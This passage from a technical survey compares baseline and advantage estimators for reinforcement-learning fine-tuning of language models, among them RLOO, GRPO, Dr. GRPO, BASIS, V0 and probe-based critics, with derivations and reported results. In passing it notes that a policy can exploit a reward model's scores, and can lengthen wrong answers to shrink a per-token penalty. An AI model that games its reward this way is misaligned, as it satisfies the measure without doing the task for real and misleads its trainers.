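The sampled estimate also keeps up with the policy, because the current policy wrote the responses being averaged. A critic's predictions lag behind because it learns from responses that earlier versions of the policy wrote, and a badly initialized critic can ruin a whole run, as it did in the long-reasoning experiments with PPO. The average needs no pretraining and no $\lambda$, and its error shrinks predictably as the number of responses grows. If a checker gives rewards of 0 or 1 and the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the average of $n$ rewards has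 a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is at most 0.18 for eight responses.

The price is that every token in a response gets the same advantage.

### A greedy response as the baseline

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ReMax*, estimate the baseline from a single extra response. For each prompt, the policy samples one response in the usual way, and the system trains on it. The policy then writes another by choosing the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. The reward of this greedy response $\bar y$ is the baseline:

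$$b(x) = r(x, \bar y), \qquad \bar y_t = \arg\max_{v}\, \pi_\theta(v \mid x, \bar y_{<t}).$$

The greedy response does not depend on the sampled one, so the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lists three features of RLHF that ReMax relies on: generating a response is fast, adding a token to the text has a deterministic result, and the reward is given for the whole response. For a 7-billion-parameter model, ReMax used about 46% less GPU memory than PPO.

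But the greedy reward can be far from the expected reward. Suppose a policy solves a problem 60% of the time and a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The expected reward is 0.6, but the baseline is either 1 or 0. If it is 1, correct responses get an advantage of zero and only incorrect ones change the policy. The average update still points in the right direction, but individual updates are noisier than necessary. Reward model scores vary more smoothly, so with them the greedy reward is probably a better estimate of the expected reward. ReMax also has to generate a response that it never trains on.

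### Leaving one response out

The leave-one-out baseline puts every response to use. The policy samples a group of $G$ responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the mean reward of the others:

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

The policy samples the responses independently, so given the prompt, the other rewards are independent of response $i$. Using their average as a baseline therefore does not bias the policy gradient, and the expected value of this baseline is the value function at that prompt. Each response is both a training example and part of the baseline for the other responses in its group.

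Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) argued for this estimator in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* They used it, together with a method for sampling without repeats, to train a model on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities). In slides for a later paper, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020), they credit the formula to a 2016 paper by Andriy Mnih and Danilo Rezende. Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to RLHF as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which treats the whole response as one action and subtracts the KL penalty from its reward.

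### RLOO and PPO on human preferences

Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with PPO on two datasets of human comparisons, Reddit summaries (93,000 pairs) and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (112,000 pairs). They trained Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, on both datasets, and Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama on the dialogues. Within each setting, all methods used the same reward model. GPT-4 then judged whether a policy's response was better than the reference text in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won.

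| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogues, Pythia | Dialogues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, average of past rewards as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Critic with $\lambda = 1$, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

RLOO did best in every comparison, but its margins over PPO are larger than the benefit of using a sampled baseline. On Llama, setting $\lambda = 1$ and removing clipping from PPO, while keeping the critic, closes 20 of the 32 points between PPO and RLOO. The remaining gap between the critic and RLOO with four responses is 7 to 12 points, some of which may come from training on four responses to each prompt.

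PPO also seems to have gone wrong in these runs. On the dialogues, its Llama policy's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO's. Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter PPO policy had a higher win rate on summaries. They used a different judge, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a well-tuned PPO was probably stronger than the 67.6% in the table suggests. The experiment is good evidence that a much simpler method was at least competitive on short responses, but weaker evidence that it was better.

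Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the result to the policy's starting point. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so gradient estimates are less noisy than in classical reinforcement learning, where the policy often starts from random parameters. Reducing the variance further therefore doesn't justify the added bias. In their PPO runs, the reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0.

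### GRPO's group mean

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO in its 2024 paper on the model DeepSeekMath. The method spread quickly after DeepSeek used it to train the reasoning model R1, released in early 2025. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective and changes how the advantage is estimated. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Group Policy Gradient*, give the formula, which applies to every token of response $i$:

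$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

The mean in the numerator includes the response's own reward, which breaks the condition for a legitimate baseline. The damage turns out to be slight. Take four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0:

| | Successful response | Each failed response |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out advantage | $1 - 0 = 1$ | $0 - \tfrac13 = -\tfrac13$ |
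| Advantage from the group mean | $1 - \tfrac14 = 0.75$ | $0 - \tfrac14 = -0.25$ |

Each number in the lower row is three quarters of the number above it. The same holds for any rewards. Writing $\bar R$ for the group mean, the other responses have a mean of $(G\bar R - R_i)/(G-1)$, so

$$R_i - \frac{G\bar R - R_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(R_i - \bar R).$$

The group mean therefore multiplies the gradient by $(G-1)/G$ without changing its direction. With four responses, this is like lowering the learning rate by 25%, and with 16 responses, by about 6%. Most developers use Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient and so cancels most of any constant factor. The factor matters a little more when the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, as it is in GRPO, because shrinking the reward gradient makes the penalty relatively stronger.

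### Dividing by the standard deviation

The denominator does change the direction of the update. In the example above, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$, so the advantages become 1.73 and $-0.58$. A group with two successes and two failures has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its advantages are 1 and $-1$.

For a single prompt, dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the gradient. Chen and colleagues show that as the group grows, the estimate approaches the true gradient divided by the standard deviation of the reward. But the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt, so prompts with nearly constant rewards get more weight in the batch. If a checker gives each response a reward of 0 or 1, a prompt with success rate $p$ has weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

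This limit overstates the effect in small groups. If a share $q$ of a group's responses is correct, the group contributes $q(1-q)$ times the difference between the average score functions of its correct and wrong responses. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the factor into $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Averaging over the possible values of $q$ gives the weight in groups of any size:

| Success rate | Weight relative to a 50% prompt, very large groups | Same, groups of 8 |
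|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 5.03 | 1.41 |

A prompt that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts mostly produces groups of eight failures, which contribute nothing. When a group contains one success, its standard deviation is 0.33 rather than the true 0.1, so dividing by it inflates the group's advantages much less than in the limit.

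In 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), which omits the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They objected that this division favours prompts that are almost always or almost never solved, so the update no longer follows the gradient of the average reward. They also stopped dividing the loss for each response by its length. With that division, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so the policy can reduce the penalty per token by making wrong answers longer. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, credits Liu and colleagues with finding and removing this length bias.

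Damek Davis and Benjamin Recht worked out in 2025 what the normalised update maximises instead, as Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The answer is an arcsine transformation of the success rate. In very large groups this follows from one line of calculus, since

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as a sensible choice of step size. They prove that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward (how fast its gradient changes as the parameters move) is at most proportional to $p(1-p)$. An optimiser can safely take longer steps where the curvature is low, and the division lengthens the steps for those prompts. Their guaranteed convergence rate is better with the division whenever the standard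 deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. The proof assumes a simplified policy, exact gradients, and prompts whose gradients are orthogonal, so that training on one prompt does not affect the others. It also compares upper bounds on the error, so it does not establish that normalised training is faster.

Their experiments, which all used checkers and groups of eight, support the division in some conditions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The two versions were level for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, the normalised version led in training accuracy by about 3 points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones, and the gap then narrowed. A 7-billion-parameter model also did better with the division when it trained on harder competition problems, though the result on unseen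 problems comes from a single run. When the training set included easy problems that the model could mostly solve from the start, the division made no measurable difference across three runs.

Both sides are right about the mathematics. The function $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ increases with $p$, so a policy that solves every prompt maximises both objectives. The division would affect only how fast each prompt improves if training on one prompt had no effect on the others, but it also changes which prompts training favours if progress on one hinders progress on another. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start of training and became more entangled later, so the objection in the Dr. GRPO paper matters more as training goes on.

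It probably also matters more in training on human preferences, because reward-model scores have no maximum that the policy could reach on every prompt, and the KL penalty forces compromises between prompts. When a group's scores are almost equal, dividing by their standard deviation also turns small differences, which may be noise, into full-sized advantages.

### Groups in which every reward is the same

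If a checker marks every response in a group as right, or every one as wrong, all advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the policy. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that estimated advantages in the remaining groups are too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones. The paper was first posted in January 2026, and a later revision limits the claim: the average error over all groups is zero, and the bias appears only when the uniform groups are excluded.

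Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability $p = 0.1$ and the group size is $G = 4$. All four responses fail with probability $0.9^4 = 0.6561$ and all succeed with probability $0.1^4 = 0.0001$, so 34.38% of groups are mixed. The mean reward over all groups is 0.1. The failed groups add nothing to it and the perfect groups add 0.0001, so the mean within the mixed groups is

$$\frac{0.1 - 0.0001}{0.3438} \approx 0.29.$$

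In the groups that affect training, the baseline is therefore almost three times the true value. A large overestimate is unavoidable here because a mixed group of four contains at least one success, so its mean is at least 0.25.

Yang and colleagues conclude that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit. In the example, a correct response in a mixed group has a true advantage of 0.9 but gets an average advantage of 0.676. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from the harmless factor $(G-1)/G$, which is three quarters here and would by itself reduce 0.9 to 0.675. With the leave-one-out baseline, the average is 0.901.

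The error that remains falls on the wrong responses. With the leave-one-out baseline, a wrong response in a mixed group gets $-0.369$ on average, although its true advantage is $-0.1$. In a group of four failures it gets 0. A wrong response has at least one successful companion with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$, and

$$0.271 \times (-0.369) + 0.729 \times 0 = -0.1.$$

The excess penalty in mixed groups makes up exactly for the missing penalty in uniform ones.

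Many developers discard uniform groups and draw new prompts until the batch is full. DAPO, a training recipe from 2025, made this popular as dynamic sampling. It might seem to turn the conditional error into a real one, because only mixed groups remain. To check, let $g_x$ be the average gradient from a group for prompt $x$, counting uniform groups as zero, and let $m_x$ be the probability that the group is mixed. The average over mixed groups alone is $g_x/m_x$, which is larger. But prompt $x$ also survives the selection only in proportion to $m_x$. If developers draw prompts uniformly, the expected gradient per retained group is

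$$\sum_x \frac{m_x}{\sum_{x'} m_{x'}} \cdot \frac{g_x}{m_x} = \frac{\sum_x g_x}{\sum_x m_x}.$$

The probabilities $m_x$ cancel in the numerator, so dropping and replacing uniform groups changes the length of the expected gradient but not its direction. For example, if one prompt has $p = 0.1$ and another has $p = 0.5$, the harder prompt supplies only 28% of the retained groups, but each contributes 2.9 times the prompt's usual average gradient. The easier prompt supplies 72%, and each contributes 1.14 times its usual average. Both prompts' average gradients are therefore multiplied by 0.82, whereas without the selection both would be multiplied by 0.5.

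The cancellation requires drawing a new prompt each time. A developer who resamples the same prompt until a mixed group appears would give the hard prompt 2.5 times the weight of the other, which changes the direction of the expected gradient. The cancellation still holds when advantages are divided by the standard deviation, because uniform groups contribute zero either way, but the expected gradient is then the reweighted one that Dr. GRPO avoids. The cancellation also fails when there is a separate KL penalty, because the penalty no longer covers the discarded responses.

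Yang and colleagues' remedy uses the history of recent batches to give hard prompts more weight. It improved GRPO and its variants on five sets of mathematics problems. Since the average gradient already pointed in the right direction, the improvement more likely comes from the extra weight on hard prompts than from correcting that direction.

Uniform groups are mainly a problem with checkers. A reward model almost never gives two different responses exactly the same score.

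### How many responses to sample

Zhou and colleagues found a compact way to describe what the group does. Write $s_i$ for the score function of response $i$. With the leave-one-out baseline, the gradient estimate for a prompt is an average over all pairs of responses in the group:

$$\hat g = \binom{G}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \tfrac12\,(s_i - s_j)(R_i - R_j).$$

Statisticians call an average of this kind a U-statistic. A pair with equal rewards contributes nothing, and any other pair makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. In the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, three of the six pairs contribute.

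The theory of U-statistics splits the estimate into three uncorrelated parts: the true gradient for the prompt, the sampling noise that would remain even with the exact value function as the baseline, and the additional noise from estimating the value. This additional noise shrinks faster than the sampling noise as the group grows. Zhou and colleagues conclude that in large groups GRPO without the division does as well as a method that uses the true value function. They also prove that no other baseline that depends only on the prompt would do better if the squared length of the score function is uncorrelated with the reward, which is the same condition under which the value function is the optimal baseline.

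Larger groups have a cost, since a developer with a fixed budget of $N$ responses per step must then use fewer prompts. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give the exact mean squared error of the gradient as

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G-1}\right).$$

Here $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient varies between prompts, $c_2$ is the noise that would remain with the exact value as baseline, and $c_3$ governs the extra noise from estimating it. A larger group increases the $c_1$ term and reduces the $c_3$ term. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best group size:

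$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

(Zhou and colleagues' version from March 2026 uses an approximate error formula and lacks the 1.) The expression does not include the budget $N$, so a developer with more computing power should add prompts and keep the group size the same.

In November 2026 Gong and colleagues estimated the ratios partway through training on five tasks with checkers. Three of the tasks are synthetic, and DAPO-Math-17k is a collection of harder mathematics problems. Putting their ratios into the formulas gives the best group size, and how much larger the error would be with other choices:

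| Task | $c_3/c_1$ | Best group size | Extra error, $G=2$ | Extra error, $G=8$ | Extra error, $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7 | 3.6 | 20% | 20% | 420% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6.3 | 47% | 1% | 134% |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7.4 | 50% | 0% | 87% |
| GSM8K | 291 | 18 | 73% | 4% | 10% |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 507 | 24 | 78% | 6% | 4% |

The best group size varies widely, but other sizes are often nearly as good. Groups of eight are within 6% of the minimum on four of the five tasks. Groups of 64, the size DeepSeek used for DeepSeekMath, are fine for the two real mathematics datasets but wasteful for the synthetic tasks. Gong and colleagues also found $c_2$ and $c_3$ nearly equal on every task, so estimating the value from the group increases the within-prompt noise by roughly $1/(G-1)$, which is 100% with two responses and 14% with eight. Zhou and colleagues saw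 the same pattern when they measured the error directly on 500 arithmetic questions. With eight responses, the error was already close to the error with the true value, and with 32 or more the two were almost indistinguishable.

The table's estimates used only the last four of the models' 28 layers, and all five tasks use checkers to score responses. Nobody has shown that the same group sizes suit reward-model scores, which differ between almost any two responses.

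The effect of group size on the trained policy is harder to detect than its effect on the gradient. With 1,024 responses per step on GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues usually got the highest accuracy with groups of 32, but most of the differences were not statistically significant over five runs. On a set of competition problems, single runs with the same budget scored between 74.9% and 78.2%. Groups of 4 did better than groups of 8, which suggests that much of the spread was due to chance.

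Gong and colleagues found that the best group size changes as the policy learns, and that the size chosen at the start is usually too large later on, whereas Zhou and colleagues argued that one size should suit an entire run. Gong and colleagues therefore re-estimate the size regularly, which lengthens training by 7% to 10%. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 45.1% on ten mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.5% for the best fixed size, 64. Fixed groups of 16 averaged 44.2% and groups of 32 averaged 41.4%, although the theory predicts similar results for all three sizes. Differences of about 3 points can therefore arise by chance, so the adaptive method's lead over the best fixed size is too small to be strong evidence that it works better.

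## Using other prompts and earlier training steps to estimate the baseline

With four responses to a prompt, the leave-one-out baseline is the average of just three rewards. If the policy solves the prompt half the time, that average has a standard error of 0.29 around a true value of 0.5. More responses would reduce the error, but each takes as much compute to generate as a response to a new prompt. Training also produces many rewards for the other prompts in the batch and for earlier attempts at the same prompt. Using these requires no extra generation, and they don't depend on the response being judged, so a baseline built from them leaves the expected gradient unchanged. However, they come from a different prompt or an older policy, so they may not match the current policy's average reward on this prompt.

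### The mean of the whole batch

The simplest method subtracts the mean reward of the entire batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed this to avoid needing a critic or a group of responses to each prompt, so one response per prompt is enough. Unlike in GRPO, the division does not give some prompts more weight than others, because all prompts share the same divisor. Including the response's own reward in the batch mean introduces a bias, but that reward has only about a thousandth of the mean's weight in a batch of 1,024, and the bias vanishes as the batch grows.

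Hu and colleagues also describe the estimator as having low variance. The baseline varies little from batch to batch, but the gradient may still be noisy. Suppose the batch mean is 0.5 and the policy solves one of the prompts 10% of the time. A wrong answer to that prompt gets an advantage of $-0.5$ instead of $-0.1$, and a correct one gets 0.5 instead of 0.9. If the length of the score function is unrelated to the reward, the noise is proportional to the reward's variance plus the squared error of the baseline, which is $0.09 + 0.16$, or nearly three times the noise with the exact value as the baseline. Using no baseline would add only 0.01 to the reward's variance.

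*BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics problems with a checker. The batch mean was a good estimate for medium-difficulty prompts and a poor one for easy and hard ones. When the standard deviation of the true values within a batch rose from 0.21 to 0.31, the squared error of the batch mean nearly doubled.

### A running estimate for each prompt

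Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, estimate the baseline from earlier training steps instead. Their system keeps a running estimate of the policy's success rate on each prompt in the dataset. When a prompt comes up, the policy writes one response. The system subtracts the old estimate from the response's reward before updating the estimate, so the baseline is independent of the response.

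The estimate lags behind the policy. With 512 single responses per step and a dataset of 17,000 prompts, about 34 steps pass between visits to the same prompt. Whitening the advantages over the batch removes any lag that all prompts share, but an error remains if the policy improves more on some prompts than on others. The first time a prompt appears, the method also has no data specific to that prompt unless developers collect responses beforehand.

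### Shrinking a prompt's mean towards the batch mean

A prompt's own mean is correct on average but noisy, while the batch mean is steady but wrong for most prompts. *Shrinking the Variance* mixes the two. The idea comes from the statisticians Stein and James, who showed around 1960 that when several unknown averages have to be estimated at once, pulling each estimate towards a common value can reduce the total squared error. For response $j$ to prompt $i$, the shrinkage baseline is

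$$b_{ij} = (1-w_i)\,\bar R_{i,-j} + w_i\,\bar R_{-i},$$

where $\bar R_{i,-j}$ is the mean reward of the prompt's other responses and $\bar R_{-i}$ is the mean reward over all other prompts. With $n$ prompts in the batch, the best weight is

$$w^* = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{v+s}.$$

Here $v$ is the average sampling variance of the leave-one-out mean, and $s$ is the variance of the true values between prompts. The batch should get more weight when the individual means are noisy and less when the prompts differ greatly in difficulty.

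The baseline is independent of the response being judged because the first mean leaves out that response, the second leaves out its whole prompt, and the method estimates $w_i$ from the other prompts alone. The gradient therefore remains unbiased, even though the baseline is a biased estimate of the prompt's value.

Suppose a large batch has four responses per prompt, and the policy solves half of the prompts 30% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. The rewards for each prompt have a variance of 0.21, so $v = 0.21/3 = 0.07$. The prompts' values lie 0.2 on either side of the batch mean of 0.5, so $s = 0.04$ and $w^* = 0.64$. If three of the responses to a 30% prompt fail, the leave-one-out baseline for the fourth is 0, whereas the mixture is $0.36 \times 0 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.32$, close to the true 0.3. The table compares the mean squared errors for this batch and for one with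 more extreme prompts.

| Success rates in the batch | Weight on batch mean | Error, leave-one-out mean | Error, batch mean | Error, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 0.64 | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.16 | 0.030 | 0.160 | 0.025 |

The published code estimates $s$ from the scatter of the observed prompt means, which includes sampling noise, so the weight is usually lower than the formula's and rarely exceeds one half. In the first row it would be about 0.36, which still halves the leave-one-out error. The lower weight may do no harm, because in experiments that varied the weight by hand on two kinds of logic puzzle, the gradient variance was lowest near 0.4.

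They measured the gain on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with mathematics problems and a checker, using large samples to approximate the true values and the true gradient:

| Responses per prompt | Reduction in the baseline's squared error | Reduction in the gradient's error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 25.1% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 5.7% |

The gradient improves less than the baseline estimate because much of the gradient's noise would remain even if the baseline were exact. The paper also reports much larger reductions in gradient variance during training, of 11%, 17%, 32% and 67% in four comparisons. A better baseline alone is unlikely to explain the largest of these, since even with two responses per prompt, a perfect estimate would remove only about half of the noise within a prompt. Gradient variance can also differ between training runs because they produce different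 policies.

The gains in accuracy were modest. On mathematics problems, with 64 prompts per step and four responses per prompt, the shrinkage baseline raised accuracy by a relative 2.3% to 5.5% over the leave-one-out baseline. On GSM8K, a model with half a billion parameters scored 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points higher with the shrinkage baseline than with the best of five alternatives, averaged over five runs. Individual runs with the shrinkage baseline differed by more than this gain.

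The researchers also tested the method with a reward model trained on 700,000 preference pairs, using 179,000 prompts to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On three sets of open-ended requests, the model had win rates of 56.7%, 7.4% and 23.4% when trained with the shrinkage baseline, and 55.3%, 5.6% and 20.2% with the leave-one-out baseline. This is the most direct evidence that information from other prompts helps in training on human preferences, although it comes from one model and one reward model.

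### One response per prompt and a cache of old ones

BASIS, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, also uses one response per prompt during training but gives each prompt its own baseline. Before training, the initial policy answers every prompt 32 or 64 times, and the system stores each prompt's success rate $\hat p_i$. These rates go out of date as the policy improves, so BASIS adjusts them:

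$$\hat V_i = \frac{\hat p_i\, e^{1/\beta}}{1-\hat p_i+\hat p_i\, e^{1/\beta}}.$$

This is the success rate of the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The training had no KL penalty, and $\beta$ only indicates how far the policy has moved. The formula multiplies the odds of success on every prompt by the same factor. At each step, BASIS fits $\beta$ to the rewards in the batch. In the main runs, $\beta$ settled near 0.4, which multiplies the odds by 12 and turns an initial success rate of 20% into 75%.

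BASIS then corrects these predictions with a weighted average of the other prompts' rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, the weights that Gong and colleagues derive simplify to

$$b_i = \hat V_i \cdot \frac{\sum_{j\neq i} R_j/(1-\hat V_j)}{\sum_{j\neq i} \hat V_j/(1-\hat V_j)}.$$

The fraction compares the other prompts' actual rewards with the rewards BASIS predicted for them, and it is almost the same for every prompt. If the batch's rewards are 5% higher than predicted, every baseline rises by about 5%. The batch therefore provides $\beta$ and one correction factor, and the cache provides all the information about which prompts are harder.

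With a cache of 64 responses per prompt, BASIS had 69% lower squared error than the batch mean, and lower error than the mean of eight fresh responses. Caching only eight responses would more than double its error. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 17,398 mathematics problems, with a checker and 512 responses per step. They combined each baseline with three update rules: GRPO; GPG, which drops the importance ratio; and GSPO, which uses one importance ratio for the whole response. They averaged the scores over seven mathematics benchmarks.

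| Update rule | Mean of 8 responses, 300 steps | Batch mean, 1 response, 300 steps | BASIS, 1 response, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% (15.5 hours) | 43.1% (17.7 hours) | 47.3% (8.3 hours) |
| GPG | 49.2% (14.0 hours) | 46.3% (12.9 hours) | 48.3% (6.4 hours) |
| GSPO | 50.2% (14.4 hours) | 49.5% (13.0 hours) | 48.1% (7.2 hours) |

BASIS roughly matched the groups of eight in half the time, excluding the time needed to build its cache. The cache requires 64 responses to each of 17,398 problems, or 1.1 million responses, more than 14 times the 76,800 that BASIS used during training. Gong and colleagues say building it takes a few hours on the same four GPUs. They consider this a small overhead because many of their experiments share one cache, but a developer who trains only once would lose much of the time saved.

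BASIS's gradient is slightly biased because it chooses $\beta$ using the whole batch, so each response has a small influence on its own baseline. The paper also describes a variant that avoids this by choosing $\beta$ from the previous batch. Another weakness is that BASIS uses a baseline of zero for any prompt that the initial policy solved either every time or never. Zero suits prompts that the policy never solves, but it is the worst choice for prompts that it always solves, where it adds noise to the gradient but no bias.

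In a small test using human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached higher rewards late in training with BASIS than with the batch mean or no baseline. The reward model was trained on 5,000 comparisons. The test measured only the reward model's scores, which a policy can learn to exploit, and did not include groups of responses. The correction factor also suits this setting less well, because multiplying a prediction only makes sense if the reward has a meaningful zero.

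### A pretrained value model as a first guess

A critic has to keep learning because the policy it evaluates keeps changing. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the value model a description of the policy as an input. The description is a list of 256 earlier prompts, each marked as a success or a failure for the current policy. V0 uses this list to predict the policy's chance of success on a new prompt. When the policy improves, the list changes but V0's parameters stay the same. A small language model turns the prompts into vectors, and a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables predicts the chance of success from these vectors and the success or failure labels.

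Different policies have different average success rates, so V0 could reduce its training error by estimating only how strong the policy is and ignoring the new prompt. To discourage this, Zhang and colleagues added a loss that trains V0 to rank prompts by difficulty for the same policy.

The paper tests V0 on mathematics problems with checked answers, using about 247 snapshots from the training of each of three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In 88% to 91% of pairs, V0 ranked a prompt that the policy usually solved above one that it usually failed, compared with 73% to 86% for success rates from the previous pass through the data. On prompts that V0 had never seen in training, it ranked only 69% to 71% of pairs correctly, and its mean squared error was 0.14 to 0.17. The average reward of two fresh responses has an expected squared error of at most 0.125, so V0 is a weak baseline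 for new prompts. The paper instead uses V0 to decide how many responses each prompt should get and which model should answer a user's request.

V0.5, from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, does build a baseline from the prediction. It treats V0's output $V$ as a first guess and checks it against the mean $\bar R$ of $k$ fresh responses, with rewards of $-1$ and $1$:

$$b = w\bar R + (1-w)V, \qquad w = \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{1/k}{(\bar R - V)^2}\right).$$

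With four responses, the baseline equals $V$ as long as the mean reward is within 0.5 of $V$, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Suppose $V = 0.2$, a 60% success rate. If two of the four responses succeed, the baseline stays at 0.2. If all four fail, $w$ is 0.83 and the baseline drops to $-0.79$. The system also samples more responses, up to 16, when $V$ and the rewards disagree.

On six mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with V0.5 beat models trained with GRPO and DAPO with 16 responses per prompt, by more than 10% on some benchmarks. All methods used the same amount of computation per step. However, training the value model beforehand took about 40 hours on 128 GPUs, and its training data included earlier runs of the same Qwen3 model. Since V0 was much less accurate on unfamiliar prompts, the gain may be smaller in a new domain. All the rewards came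 from rules, so the result does not directly show how well V0.5 works with preference-trained reward models.

V0.5 explicitly accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. Zhang and colleagues bound the bias of the baseline, but the gradient's bias has a different cause, the dependence of both $\bar R$ and $w$ on the response being judged. The effect is greatest in small groups. With a single response, a success on a prompt where $V = -0.9$ should have an advantage of 1.9, but the formula moves the baseline towards that success and reduces the advantage to 0.53. Rare successes on hard prompts, which carry the most information, therefore lose most of their advantage. Training failed to converge with one or two responses per prompt. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to chance results that lead the system to reject a good guess, and the reduced advantages probably contributed. With fixed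 groups of four or eight, V0.5 still outperformed GRPO with groups of 16.

### Predicting the value from the policy's internal states

While writing a response, the policy computes internal vectors that contain information about how hard the prompt is and how likely the answer is to be right. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn et al., 2026) trains a linear regression, called a probe, to predict the expected reward from averages of these vectors over the last tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning, and from measures of how uncertain the policy was about its next tokens. The policy has already computed all of these inputs, so the probe adds very little computation.

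Information from the reasoning makes the prediction more accurate, but it depends on the response. If the probe recognised a correct solution, it would predict a high reward, and subtracting that prediction would cancel the credit the solution deserved. Choi and colleagues solve this with two independent responses per prompt. The baseline for the first response comes from the internal states of the second, and vice versa:

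$$b_1 = f(\phi_2), \qquad b_2 = f(\phi_1),$$

where $\phi_i$ are the features of response $i$ and $f$ is the probe. The system updates the probe only after computing the baselines for the current batch, so the gradient stays unbiased.

The exchange made a large difference. In training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, the full method averaged 50.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 40.7% when each baseline came from the response's own internal states. A probe that took only the prompt as input, and so needed just one response, reached 47.5%.

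The main experiments used 92,000 prompts from six domains, including code, science and logic, all with automatic checkers. Choi and colleagues gave each method an equal compute budget and averaged the scores over 17 benchmarks:

| Model | Leave-one-out, 2 responses | DAPO, 8 responses | Internal states, 2 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 56.42% | 56.75% | 58.10% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 48.32% | 47.96% | 49.92% |

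The first column is the fairest comparison with the last, because the two differ only in how the method estimates the baseline. The better estimate improved results by about 1.6 percentage points. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether internal states predict the noisier, graded scores of a reward model equally well.

### Subtracting predicted advantages as well

All the methods so far try to estimate the value function more accurately. ABC, the method of Pan and colleagues, replaces the plain value baseline with something that can remove more noise. Its critic predicts both the value $\hat V_t$ before each token and an advantage $\hat A_t(u)$ for every possible next token $u$, adjusted so that the advantages average zero under the policy. For a response with a single reward $R$ at the end, the gradient estimate for token $t$ is

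$$\Big(R - \hat V_t - \sum_{k \ge t} \hat A_k(y_k)\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;+\; \sum_u \hat A_t(u)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(u \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

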